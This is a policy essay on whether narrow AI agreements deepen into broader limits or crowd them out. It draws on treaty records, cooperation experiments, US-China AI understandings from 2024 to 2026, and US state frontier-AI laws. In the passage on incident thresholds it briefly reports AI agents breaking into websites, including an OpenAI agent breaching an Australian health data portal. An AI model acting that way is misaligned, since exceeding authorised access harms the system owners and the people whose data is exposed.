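The same gap makes it almost impossible to detect when a weak agreement acts as a ceiling. If a weak treaty on some pollutant led governments to abandon a strict one, the database would contain one treaty that never changed, just as it would if the problem had needed no further rules. Limão could detect blockage only because tariffs on comparable goods showed what might otherwise have happened, and treaties that cover a whole subject have no such comparison.

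Counts of formal changes to an agreement can also miss broader limits adopted outside it. The Ottawa ban on landmines was a new treaty, so a study designed like Laurens and colleagues' would not record it as a change to the 1980 weapons convention.

### A base rate for AI

A base rate, the share of similar cases in which something happened, is a sensible starting point for a forecast. The environmental figures suggest that a narrow AI treaty, if governments signed one, would more likely than not go decades without formal change. A forecast that it would grow therefore needs a reason to think it differs from the typical environmental treaty. The figures also give some reason to expect more change from a treaty with regular meetings than from one without.

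These studies do not give the probability that a narrow AI agreement leads to a general limit. The 38 per cent figure covers every kind of change within the same treaty. A move from reporting incidents to capping training would mean a much stricter rule on a different subject, probably in a new agreement, and none of these studies measures how often that happens. The 62 per cent of agreements that never changed also doesn't show how often narrow agreements block broader limits.

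Both environmental samples contain only legally binding treaties with at least three parties, so they would exclude the existing US-China agreements even if those concerned the environment. The 2024 nuclear understanding, for example, is a political statement by two leaders. Bélanger and Morin excluded two-party treaties because two governments can change one by agreeing to, without a special procedure. The large difference that amendment clauses seem to make in the sampled treaties may therefore not exist between the United States and China.

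Military hotlines and agreements between rival navies to avoid collisions, including those that lapsed, would be a closer comparison. Even for the environment, Laurens and colleagues found no comprehensive data on how two-party agreements change.

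## Experiments on starting small and on crowding out

Experiments can supply the comparison that treaty records lack. Economists have used them to test whether people who cooperate for small stakes go on to cooperate for large ones. Other researchers have tested for crowding out, in which people support a strong measure less because a weak one exists.

Starting small helped most in games where nobody could gain by cheating, and much less where somebody could. Weak measures lowered support for strong ones in several large survey experiments, but at least one pair of studies found the opposite.

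### When cheating pays

Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, had 110 undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin play a game with two stages. In each stage a player either pulls some points towards himself or pushes three times as many to the other player. The amounts a player can pull add up to 10 over the two stages, and the researchers varied how much of that came first. With 4 points in the first stage and 6 in the second, a game between two players, Ann and Ben, goes like this:

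1. Ann and Ben each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to pull 4 or push 12.
2. If both push, each gets 12. If both pull, each gets 4. If Ann pushes and Ben pulls, Ben gets 16 and Ann gets nothing.
3. Both see the result.
4. They choose again, this time between pulling 6 and pushing 18. If Ann pushes and Ben pulls, Ben gets 24 and Ann again gets nothing.

Ben earns more in each stage by pulling, whatever Ann does in that stage. But if both push twice, each finishes with 30 points, compared with 10 if both pull twice. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma played twice. The first stage resembles a narrow agreement and the second a broader one.

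Each student played 20 of these games and never met the same opponent twice, which gave 1,100 games in all. The table shows how often players pushed and how many of the 60 possible points each pair earned together.

| Share of the stakes in the second stage | Pushed in the first stage | Pushed in the second stage | Pair's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | No stakes | 25.4 |
| 10% | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
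| 30% | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 50% | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 60% | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 70% | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 90% | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |
| All | No stakes | 10% | 24.2 |

Pairs earned the most when the second stage was somewhat larger than the first. They earned 35 per cent more than in the worst arrangement, which put everything into a single stage, but only about 5 per cent more than with two equal stages.

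Keeping the first promise was also a poor predictor of keeping the second. Both players pushed in the first stage of 232 games that had points at stake in both stages. In the second stage, both pushed again in only 26 of those games, and both switched to pulling in 127. Many players seem to have cooperated while the stakes were small so that the other player would trust them when the stakes were large, which is the weakness in Kydd's theory of reassurance. Players did not cooperate more with practice. They pushed in the second stage 11 per cent of the time in each student's last ten games, compared with 20 per cent over the whole session.

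The design probably makes starting small look worse than it would be between governments. Players knew the second stage was the last and that they would never meet again, so they had no future cooperation to protect. The United States and China can expect to deal with each other indefinitely. But a government that used a training cap to take a decisive lead in AI might not care about later deals, in which case the cap would resemble the last stage of the game.

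In *Building rational cooperation on their own* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2019), players divided the stakes themselves. They tended to start small, and the benefit was larger than when the researchers imposed the same division. This may be because players learn something about each other's intentions from a proposal to start small. If so, a narrow agreement that both governments wanted as a first step might build more trust than one they signed because nothing else was available.

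### When nobody gains by cheating

In some situations, each side wants to cooperate as long as the others do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but are tempted to settle for a hare if they doubt one another. In *One Step at a Time*, Asher, Nikolov and Ye (2015) tested whether raising the stakes slowly helps people cooperate in such a game.

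They ran it in Beijing in July 2010 with 256 people, mostly students, in groups of four. In every period each person had 20 points and could give a fixed stake to the group or give nothing. If all four gave, each got the stake back and the same amount again. If anyone held back, those who had given lost their stake. At a stake of 14, a person who gives ends the period with 34 points if everyone else gives and 6 if anyone does not. Keeping the points guarantees 20. If p is the chance that all three others give, giving is worth

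34p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 28p,

which is more than 20 when p is above 0.5. The same threshold applies at a stake of 2, so on paper the small stake is no easier. It helps only if people expect others to be braver with 2 points than with 14, and then carry that confidence upwards.

All groups faced the high stake in the last six of the twelve periods, and the first six differed:

- Some groups faced the high stake from the start. In the final period, everyone gave in 3 of these 18 groups.
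- Others had a stake of 2 for six periods, followed by a jump to the high stake. Everyone gave in 6 of 18.
- The rest had a stake that rose by 2 each period, from 2 to 12, before reaching the high stake. Everyone gave in 11 of 18.

An exact test shows that a gap as wide as the one between 11 groups and 3 would appear by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. The gap between 11 and 6 is weaker evidence, because one that size would appear by chance about 18 per cent of the time. The researchers registered the study in 2015, five years after running it, so the registration cannot show that they chose their analysis in advance.

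If the difference between slow steps and a jump is real, it matters for AI agreements, because going from an incident channel to a cap on training would be a jump. In the experiment, six periods of success at a low stake did not prepare most groups for a jump. Scher and colleagues sketched a hypothetical sequence that is closer to the slow path, since it has several steps before any cap.

The researchers then mixed everyone into new groups. People whose stakes had risen gradually carried their trust over to new partners, so they were 12.2 percentage points more likely to give when they joined. They soon gave less, once they found that their new partners did not always give.

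Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, increased the number of players instead of the stakes. Each player picks an effort from 1 to 7, and the group's result depends on its lowest choice. With e for a player's own effort and m for the lowest in the group, the payoff in dollars is

0.20 + 0.20m − 0.10e.

Each player earns 90 cents if everyone picks 7 and 30 cents if everyone picks 1. A player who picks 7 loses 30 cents if anyone else picks 1, so one player who doubts the others and picks a low number can reduce everyone's earnings.

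In Weber's experiment, all five groups that began with twelve people sank to the lowest effort level. Weber also started twelve groups with two people and added the others slowly, usually one at a time. In nine of these groups, the newcomers had seen the earlier results. Five of the nine kept their minimum effort at 3 or above for at least two periods at full size, and in three of those five the minimum reached 7. The other three groups, whose newcomers had not seen the results, had all collapsed by the time they had eight members.

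These numbers are small. When Weber counted each group as one observation, the grown groups that knew their history did better than those that started large, but the p-value was 0.1, which is suggestive at best. A later experiment with a different design, *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination Via Voluntary Group Formation*, gives some support. Players could leave a group or merge with another, and large, fully cooperative groups formed in most of the communities.

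In one of Weber's groups, the lowest effort fell by one as new people joined. Members came to expect the drop and lowered their effort in advance. Similarly, if each new member of an AI agreement demanded a concession, existing members might start weakening their compliance before the next country joined.

Gradual change does not always work best in laboratory experiments. Offerman and van der Veen (2013) studied subsidies for contributing to a shared good after people had failed to cooperate. When the final subsidy was substantial, introducing it at once raised contributions more than phasing it in. Recovering from failed cooperation is a different problem from building on early success, but it may be closer to the position of two governments that already distrust each other.

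Whether small steps help therefore depends largely on which game a training cap resembles. If each government would rather stop than race, and fears only that the other will carry on, the cap is a stag hunt and small steps could help a lot. If each would like to carry on while the other stops, it is a prisoner's dilemma, and the Wisconsin results give little reason for optimism. Which game applies depends mostly on how dangerous leaders think frontier AI is, because a leader who expects a military advantage from it gains a great deal by building it alone, while one who expects to lose control of it gains nothing.

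### Weak measures and support for strong ones

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, by Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz, used experiments to test whether companies can forestall a law by restraining themselves. The researchers described voluntary environmental programmes to voters, environmental activists and government officials, then measured their support for stricter regulation. Modest programmes lowered support in all three groups.

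Surprisingly, activists reacted this way even though they follow the subject closely and might be expected to recognise a weak programme. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. The 2017 draft of *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* had reported an effect only when nearly all companies joined. A pledge by one AI developer would therefore probably reduce demand for a law less than a pledge by all the leading ones.

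*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* reports two studies with the opposite result. When companies announced that they were changing a practice, public support for a law requiring the same change could rise, although the effect depended on people's politics. One explanation is that the announcement led people to think the practice needed regulating.

The two results may be compatible because the first concerns a law that would go well beyond the voluntary programme, while the second concerns a law that would require what companies had already begun to do. If that explains the difference, an industry pledge to report AI incidents could help with deepening, by raising support for a law on reporting, but hinder a general limit, by lowering support for a cap on training. This is only a hypothesis, since no experiment seems to have compared both kinds of law after the same pledge.

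Government measures can have a similar effect. *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) reports six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. Offering participants a "nudge" that enrols households in a green electricity plan unless they opt out reduced support for a carbon tax, even though participants could have had both. The researchers think the nudge gave false hope that the problem could be solved without much cost.

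They could also remove the effect by playing down the economic cost of the tax and disclosing how little the nudge would achieve. The nudge then no longer reduced support for the tax, and people still liked the nudge. This is the most useful result in either group of experiments for anyone negotiating a narrow AI agreement, because it suggests that the agreement and the way governments describe it can have separate effects. Presenting an incident channel as an answer to AI risk might weaken support for a cap, while presenting it as a way to pass on warnings might not. Governments that want credit for a summit have a reason to prefer the first description.

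People's own efforts can also reduce their support for policy. Werfel (2017), in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy when sufficient progress is perceived*, surveyed more than 14,000 people in Japan. He asked a randomly chosen group to report what they had done to save energy after the Fukushima nuclear plant shut down. This group was then less likely than the people he had not asked to support a higher tax on carbon emissions. The difference was larger among those who had done more, but he did not randomly assign how much people did, so those who saved more energy may differ in other ways.

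Werfel only reminded people of the energy they had saved, without changing how much they saved. This suggests that the effect of a narrow AI agreement could depend on how often people hear about it. An agreement that drops out of the news may neither reassure nor alarm anyone.

Results like these do not show how common crowding out is. *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki et al., 2019) combined experiments on whether one environmentally friendly act makes another more or less likely. The average effects on later behaviour and policy support were close to zero, and the effect on stated intentions was small and positive. Most of these experiments concern private habits such as recycling, so they provide little direct evidence about treaties. An average near zero could also mean that support fell among some people and rose among others. Still, it makes a large, automatic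 crowding-out effect unlikely. Crowding out seems to occur only when people see a weak measure as a solution and would rather avoid paying for a strong one.

### From students and survey respondents to governments

The students in Wisconsin earned between about $7 and $24, and those in Beijing earned about $3, enough for a day or two of ordinary meals on campus. A government that wrongly trusts a rival risks far more and has to live with the consequences. Higher stakes might make officials more careful than the students, or they might make cheating more tempting.

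Players also learn quickly and for certain whether others cooperated, whereas the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention in secret for years.

A government, unlike a player in these games, is made up of many people. An official who trusts the other side may still face a legislature or an army that does not, and a new leader may ignore what the last one learned. No one in the games has a role like that of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose opposition would have defeated the 1963 test ban.

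The crowding-out experiments apply somewhat better to democracies, because voters, activists and officials are among the people who create pressure for a law. But respondents answered soon after reading about the weak measure, and the effect might fade within weeks. A fall in support may also have no effect on policy. If support for a cap dropped from 70 to 60 per cent, a majority would still want it, though a fall from 52 to 47 could matter in a referendum. Most legislation depends less on majorities than on how hard a small number of people push, which a question about support measures poorly. These experiments also provide very little evidence about China, whose government faces no competitive election over AI policy.

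### The missing experiment on AI

No published experiment up to late 2026 appears to have asked people or officials to judge a general AI limit after telling some of them, at random, about a company pledge or a narrow agreement. It would not be hard to run. Everyone would read the same short account of the risks of frontier AI, and the researcher would then divide them into four groups:

- The first reads nothing more.
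- The second reads that the United States and China will test each other's most capable models before release.
- The third reads the same, with a sentence saying that the agreement does not limit what anyone may build.
- The fourth reads that every leading developer has promised to carry out such tests.

All four groups would then say whether they support a cap on training and, separately, a law requiring tests. A testing agreement is a better subject than the incident channel because it does not exist yet. Some people in the first group would already know about the channel, which would make its effect look smaller. However, the researcher would have to present the testing agreement as hypothetical, which would make the experiment less realistic.

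If support for the cap were lower in the second group than in the first, that would be evidence of crowding out. If support in the third group then matched the first, one honest sentence would have been enough to prevent it. Higher support for the testing law in the fourth group would suggest that pledges help get the same commitments passed into law. Because people give up nothing by saying yes in a survey, the researcher should also give each person a small bonus and let them donate part of it to a campaign for the cap, then ask the same questions a month later.

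The experiment would need about 1,570 people in each group, or nearly 6,300 altogether, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in support from 50 to 45 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Officials are much harder to recruit. With 200 in each group, the researcher could reliably detect only a difference of about 14 points or more, so failing to find an effect among officials would be weak evidence that there is none.

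A laboratory game could test the same thing between rivals. In the experiments on rising stakes, the researcher decides that a larger game will follow the small one, but governments that have signed a narrow agreement can stop there. A better design would let players who had finished a small game vote on whether to play a larger one or repeat the small one, and would offer other players the large game from the start. If players who had cooperated in the small game chose the large one less often than those offered it from the start, the small step would be discouraging the larger one even though everyone had kept their promises.

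## AI agreements between governments since 2024

No experiment has yet shown how a narrow AI agreement affects support for a broad one, so the most direct evidence is the short record of agreements between governments. Between 2024 and 2026, agreements between the United States and China seem to have widened from nuclear weapons to AI accidents, and then perhaps to military operations in general. But neither country has accepted a duty that clearly requires it to change what it was already doing, and the broadest promise is known only from one American official's account.

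### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to open government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. The two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, according to the White House, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary included the same point. The presidents also said that both countries should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", but this wording does not rule out anything specific.

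The United States, Britain and France had already made the nuclear commitment for their own weapons in 2022. The Lima statement mainly added China to that commitment, and the United States made no new concession by repeating it.

### From a "protocol" to a dialogue

The two governments announced no further AI agreement for eighteen months. On 14 May 2026, while Donald Trump was visiting Beijing, Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would set up a "protocol" on best practices, to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Bessent was describing one official's plan, not an agreed text. The quotation comes from Awesome Capital's *Bessent* (2026), a blog post that copies a news report.

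Bessent also said China would not be having these discussions if it were ahead. He planned to put American best practices and values into the arrangement and "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. If he was right about China's motives, the dialogue depends on the size of the American lead and very little on any trust built in Geneva or Lima.

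Alarm about powerful AI models is another possible cause. In the same interview, Bessent discussed one such model, Mythos, from the American developer Anthropic, and described the Treasury's work with the eleven largest US banks to patch weaknesses in their systems. Either cause could have led to a dialogue in 2026 even if nobody had met in 2024.

Scholars differed over what the Beijing summit achieved. Fudan University (2026) thought it had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue, while *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from Stanford University's DigiChina forum, called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

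In September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments put their plan for an AI dialogue in writing, but each published its own text. The American text, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and gives its purpose as discussing the technology's dangers and advantages. The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

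Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and the White House said both countries had agreed to use his term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. This disagreement has been harmless so far, but the two governments still have to agree on what counts as an incident.

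Both texts say that the countries "agree to establish" a communication channel for incidents, which means they promised to create one later. Two months afterwards, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* said the countries had agreed in principle to explore the mechanism, and that its scope and operation were still unclear.

The specialists VOA interviewed in the autumn expected different thresholds for reporting. Paul Triolo expected governments to report an AI agent that broke into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably meet Triolo's threshold but might well fall short of Chan's. The Australian government said that an OpenAI agent had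 breached one of its health data portals, but that incident might fall outside both thresholds because Australia is not part of the arrangement.

On 10 November Bessent added two subjects to the dialogue's agenda. In prepared remarks for a New York audience, he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also said that as the technology advances, "so will the need to engage in new areas of risk management", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His remarks come close to describing a plan to widen the agreement, but they commit neither country to anything.

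Exchanging testing methods would be much weaker than the hypothetical testing agreement, under which each government would let the other's specialists examine its models. But if both countries' laboratories measured dangerous abilities in the same way, negotiators of a deployment licence could later adopt those methods.

### The Shenzhen understanding

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The next day China threatened countermeasures. A training cap would require the two countries to count and monitor these chips together, but they were still using the chips against each other.

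According to the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account quotes no agreement on military AI. At the regional summit in the same city, Trump said that the United States opposed global rules that could control or stifle the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

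The claim about military decisions came from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had reached an understanding. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it from the one interview:

- humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
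- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first of these would require a person to take part each time a drone chose a target. The third would let a general order an offensive and leave every later choice of target to machines. The effect of the second depends on what counts as a major action. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

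Bessent was in a good position to know what the presidents said, since he sat beside Trump at the start of the meeting (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Trump's remarks were vaguer. He announced "joint guardrails" at a press conference and told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if these would destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). American policy also gives some reason to doubt the strictest version. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones.

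If Bessent's account is accurate, the two countries widened their 2024 understanding within two years, but in a weaker form, because neither government has written down the military promise as both did the nuclear one. The joint statement that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen covered nuclear risk but left out the military promise. That omission isn't conclusive, because a promise between two countries would fit awkwardly in a statement by three.

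The next chance to put it in writing was the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi planned to meet for the fourth time in 2026. The meeting had not yet taken place when The Korea Times published *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) on 3 December. Tariff cuts and a trade truce due to expire on 10 January 2027 also competed with AI for attention.

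A related military agreement had progressed slowly. In September the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". A working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, but disagreements within the US administration were holding up the text, according to The Korea Times.

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the United States and China signed in 1998, gives some idea of how such channels develop. Under the agreement, officers from both countries discuss how to avoid accidents between their ships and aircraft. The two governments added non-binding rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014 and 2015. China cancelled the talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. A working group that met in Shanghai in November 2026 was still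 discussing unsafe encounters.

Over 28 years, the maritime agreement deepened a little, stopped working during a crisis and never led to limits on either navy. One case can't show how often such agreements lead to broader limits, but this one involves the same two governments and a similar promise, so it is probably a better guide to the AI incident channel than the Montreal Protocol is.

### Autonomous weapons

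An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself after a person activates it. Governments have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty whose weak rules on mines preceded the Ottawa ban. In 2016 they told a group of government experts to explore options and agree on possible recommendations. In 2023 they told the group to formulate elements of an instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding.

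The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 with another small step. According to Anews, the experts have two years to "elaborate" an instrument and will recommend in 2028 whether it should be legally binding. They had reached consensus on some of its possible elements before the conference.

Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reported that most countries wanted a binding agreement but the United States and Russia opposed one. Julien Thoni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, said that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". A mandate to negotiate would have implied that governments had decided to make a treaty. RTS broadcasts in French, so "develop" and "elaborate" are probably two translations of *élaborer*.

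Thoni and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, both called the result a "significant achievement". Nakamitsu acknowledged that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding instrument finished by the end of 2026, but said the path to one was "still open". The International Committee of the Red Cross, however, regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate", as Anews reported. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the result a "watered-down mandate".

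The mandates have become steadily more ambitious, from exploring options to writing a text, and the experts reused earlier work at each stage. This is some evidence that limited steps lead to broader ones. But after twelve years of talks, the convention still has no rule on autonomous weapons, and any government can block one because the parties decide by consensus.

The new mandate could also delay a treaty on autonomous weapons in another forum. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly that called for negotiations on an instrument, and more than 95 supported a treaty during the Geneva conference. Canada moved talks on a landmine ban out of the same convention with far fewer governments behind it. If the Geneva conference had collapsed, supporters of a treaty might have done the same, perhaps through the General Assembly. Now their more cautious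 allies can argue for waiting until 2028. If the supporters start separate negotiations before then, the mandate will not have held them back.

Some states in the talks also oppose new rules by arguing that international humanitarian law, which already applies to autonomous weapons, is adequate. This resembles IATA's argument about CORSIA, though humanitarian law is decades older than modern AI.

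On 20 November, when Bessent was describing a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions as an important achievement, American diplomats in Geneva had a chance to help turn a similar commitment into law but opposed doing so. The two positions were not necessarily contradictory, because a government can make such a promise and still oppose a treaty that requires it. But the opposition suggests that Washington did not see the Shenzhen understanding as a first step towards binding rules.

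### Summits and the Council of Europe convention

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration imposed no duties, but more summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi.

The Bletchley summit led to an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report is AI's closest equivalent to the Montreal Protocol's assessment panels, but there is no treaty that governments could tighten in response to its findings. The Seoul summit of May 2024 prepared the way for a network of national AI safety institutes. Many of the governments there also agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks from frontier AI, with proposals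 due by the Paris summit in February 2025.

The Paris statement contained no shared thresholds, which could have become part of a general limit, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it. By then the summits had expanded from frontier risks to jobs, energy and access to AI, while work on frontier risks had stalled. Their titles also changed, from "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley to "AI Action Summit" in Paris and "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi in 2026. A change of government in Washington probably explains more of these changes than the weakness of the Bletchley declaration does.

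In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The panel and dialogue may reduce uncertainty about AI's dangers, but they cannot restrict its development.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, produced the only legally binding agreement in this group, the Framework Convention on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day. It requires parties to ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must also consider whether particular uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but each party decides for itself.

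The convention leaves out national defence, does not oblige parties to apply it to activities that protect national security, and lets each party choose how to deal with private companies. A government could therefore comply fully while its companies trained models of any size. The convention also sets up a conference of the parties, where member governments meet regularly. Such meetings are one of the features that Laurens and colleagues associated with treaty change. But China is not a party, so the conference would be a poor place to start work on a training cap.

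### How the agreements compare

The last column of the table shows whether anyone has visibly used an agreement to argue for or against a general limit on frontier AI.

| Agreement | Subject added | Duty imposed | Body created | Use in arguments over general limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | AI risks | None | None | None evident |
| Nuclear understanding, November 2024 | Decisions to use nuclear weapons | Political promise, which Washington had already made | None | For: Scher and colleagues build their hypothetical path to a training cap on it |
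| US-China dialogue and channel, September 2026 | AI incidents; testing methods proposed in November | Promise to talk and to set up a channel | A dialogue; the channel is only planned | None evident from either government |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026, on Bessent's account | Military decisions in general | Spoken promise, in three versions | None | Bessent paired it with a case for staying ahead |
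| Autonomous weapons mandate, November 2026 | None; it continues talks begun in 2014 | Experts must work on a text until 2028 | None; it renews an existing group | None evident |
| Summit series, from 2023 | Frontier risks, then economic and social issues | None binding | Scientific report; network of institutes | For: the Seoul work on risk thresholds, which Paris did not complete |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding on parties, with large exceptions | Conference of the parties | None evident |

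The agreements have added subjects much faster than duties. This fits the selection problem that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom described, because governments can easily add a subject when they promise so little about it. A more revealing test is whether a later agreement uses something an earlier one built. The US-China sequence has mainly carried forward the phrase "human control", which Chinese officials have extended from nuclear weapons to AI in general. A shared phrase could help negotiators, but much less than staff, definitions or inspection methods would.

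American chip controls may provide more of what a training cap needs than any of these agreements. To enforce the rule of 16 November, officials will need to know who rents computing power in overseas data centres, and a cap would require similar records. But a rival is unlikely to trust those records if it sees them as a tool for holding it back. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), so the controls could also make a cap harder to agree on.

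Bessent came closest to using a narrow agreement against broader limits. When CNBC asked how the United States could work with China to restrict military AI and still win the race, he said the two matters were separate and American laboratories should "continue at the frontier". His answer shows how a government could present human control of weapons as the cooperative part of its AI policy and leave development unrestricted, though he did not say that the military understanding made a training cap unnecessary.

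At least one supporter of a general limit still wanted one after the Shenzhen meeting. Days later, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, according to VOA. Her statement is little evidence of wider public opinion, and neither Washington nor Beijing had drafted a training cap that it could then abandon. Until a government drafts a general limit on AI, a narrow agreement could be weakening support for one without producing visible evidence like Europe's suspension of its carbon price on flights.

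## Company pledges and national AI rules

American legislators have drafted strict rules for frontier AI, and one such bill passed a state legislature. This makes it easier to tell whether weak rules displaced strong ones within the United States than between governments. In California, the strict bill failed before any weaker law on frontier AI existed, and states have since revived some of its requirements. California has written company promises to publish safety plans into law, but not promises to stop work on a model that is too dangerous.

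### Pledges from 2023 to early 2026

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, and eight more joined that September. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting the files that contain a finished model and reporting publicly on what their systems could do. In October Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. The order came about three months after the first pledges, but the White House had said in July that it was already preparing one, so the pledges probably did little to cause it. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

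Companies kept the 2023 pledges unevenly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed about their compliance, and the average score was 53 per cent. The average for protecting model files was 17 per cent, though a company may have good reason not to describe its security.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies went further. Each promised to publish a safety framework stating the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. This was close to a general limit, but each company would set its own threshold and decide whether a model had crossed it.

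Anthropic had made a similar promise in 2023, when it said it would pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It removed that pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The policy relies more on published risk reports and safety roadmaps.

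Anthropic therefore abandoned the part of its pledge that would have limited development and expanded the part that required disclosure. A company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, so this suggests that a limit on development has to bind every developer. The change is poor evidence that the pledge had been blocking a law, because California's legislature passed a strict bill less than a year after Anthropic first made the pledge.

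### What the states added after California's veto

That bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, partly because a law that covered only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. People usually make that argument against weak measures, but SB 1047 was the strictest bill available.

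Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended transparency and outside verification in a 2025 report. Scott Wiener, the state senator who had written SB 1047, drew on the report for a narrower bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

| Measure | Main duties it added |
|---|---|
| California SB 53, signed September 2025 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report when releasing a model; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
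| New York RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | Similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours; a state oversight office |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Safety audits |
| California laws of October 2026 | A process for validating AI auditors |

The framework that SB 53 requires is much like the one companies promised in Seoul. This is the best evidence of a ratchet in the American record, because legislators reused a specific tool that the pledge had created. Growth was easy because the largest developers had already written such frameworks, and the law required little that they weren't already doing. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom described the same selection problem in treaties.

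SB 53 also lets a company rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification. The law had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it gave California no power to enforce that promise.

California's SB 53, a weak law, may have held back a stronger one in New York. The legislature's version of the RAISE Act would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version that left out that ban and followed California's text much more closely. She might have weakened the bill anyway, since AI companies were lobbying against it, but SB 53 gave her a respectable alternative that another large state had already adopted. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

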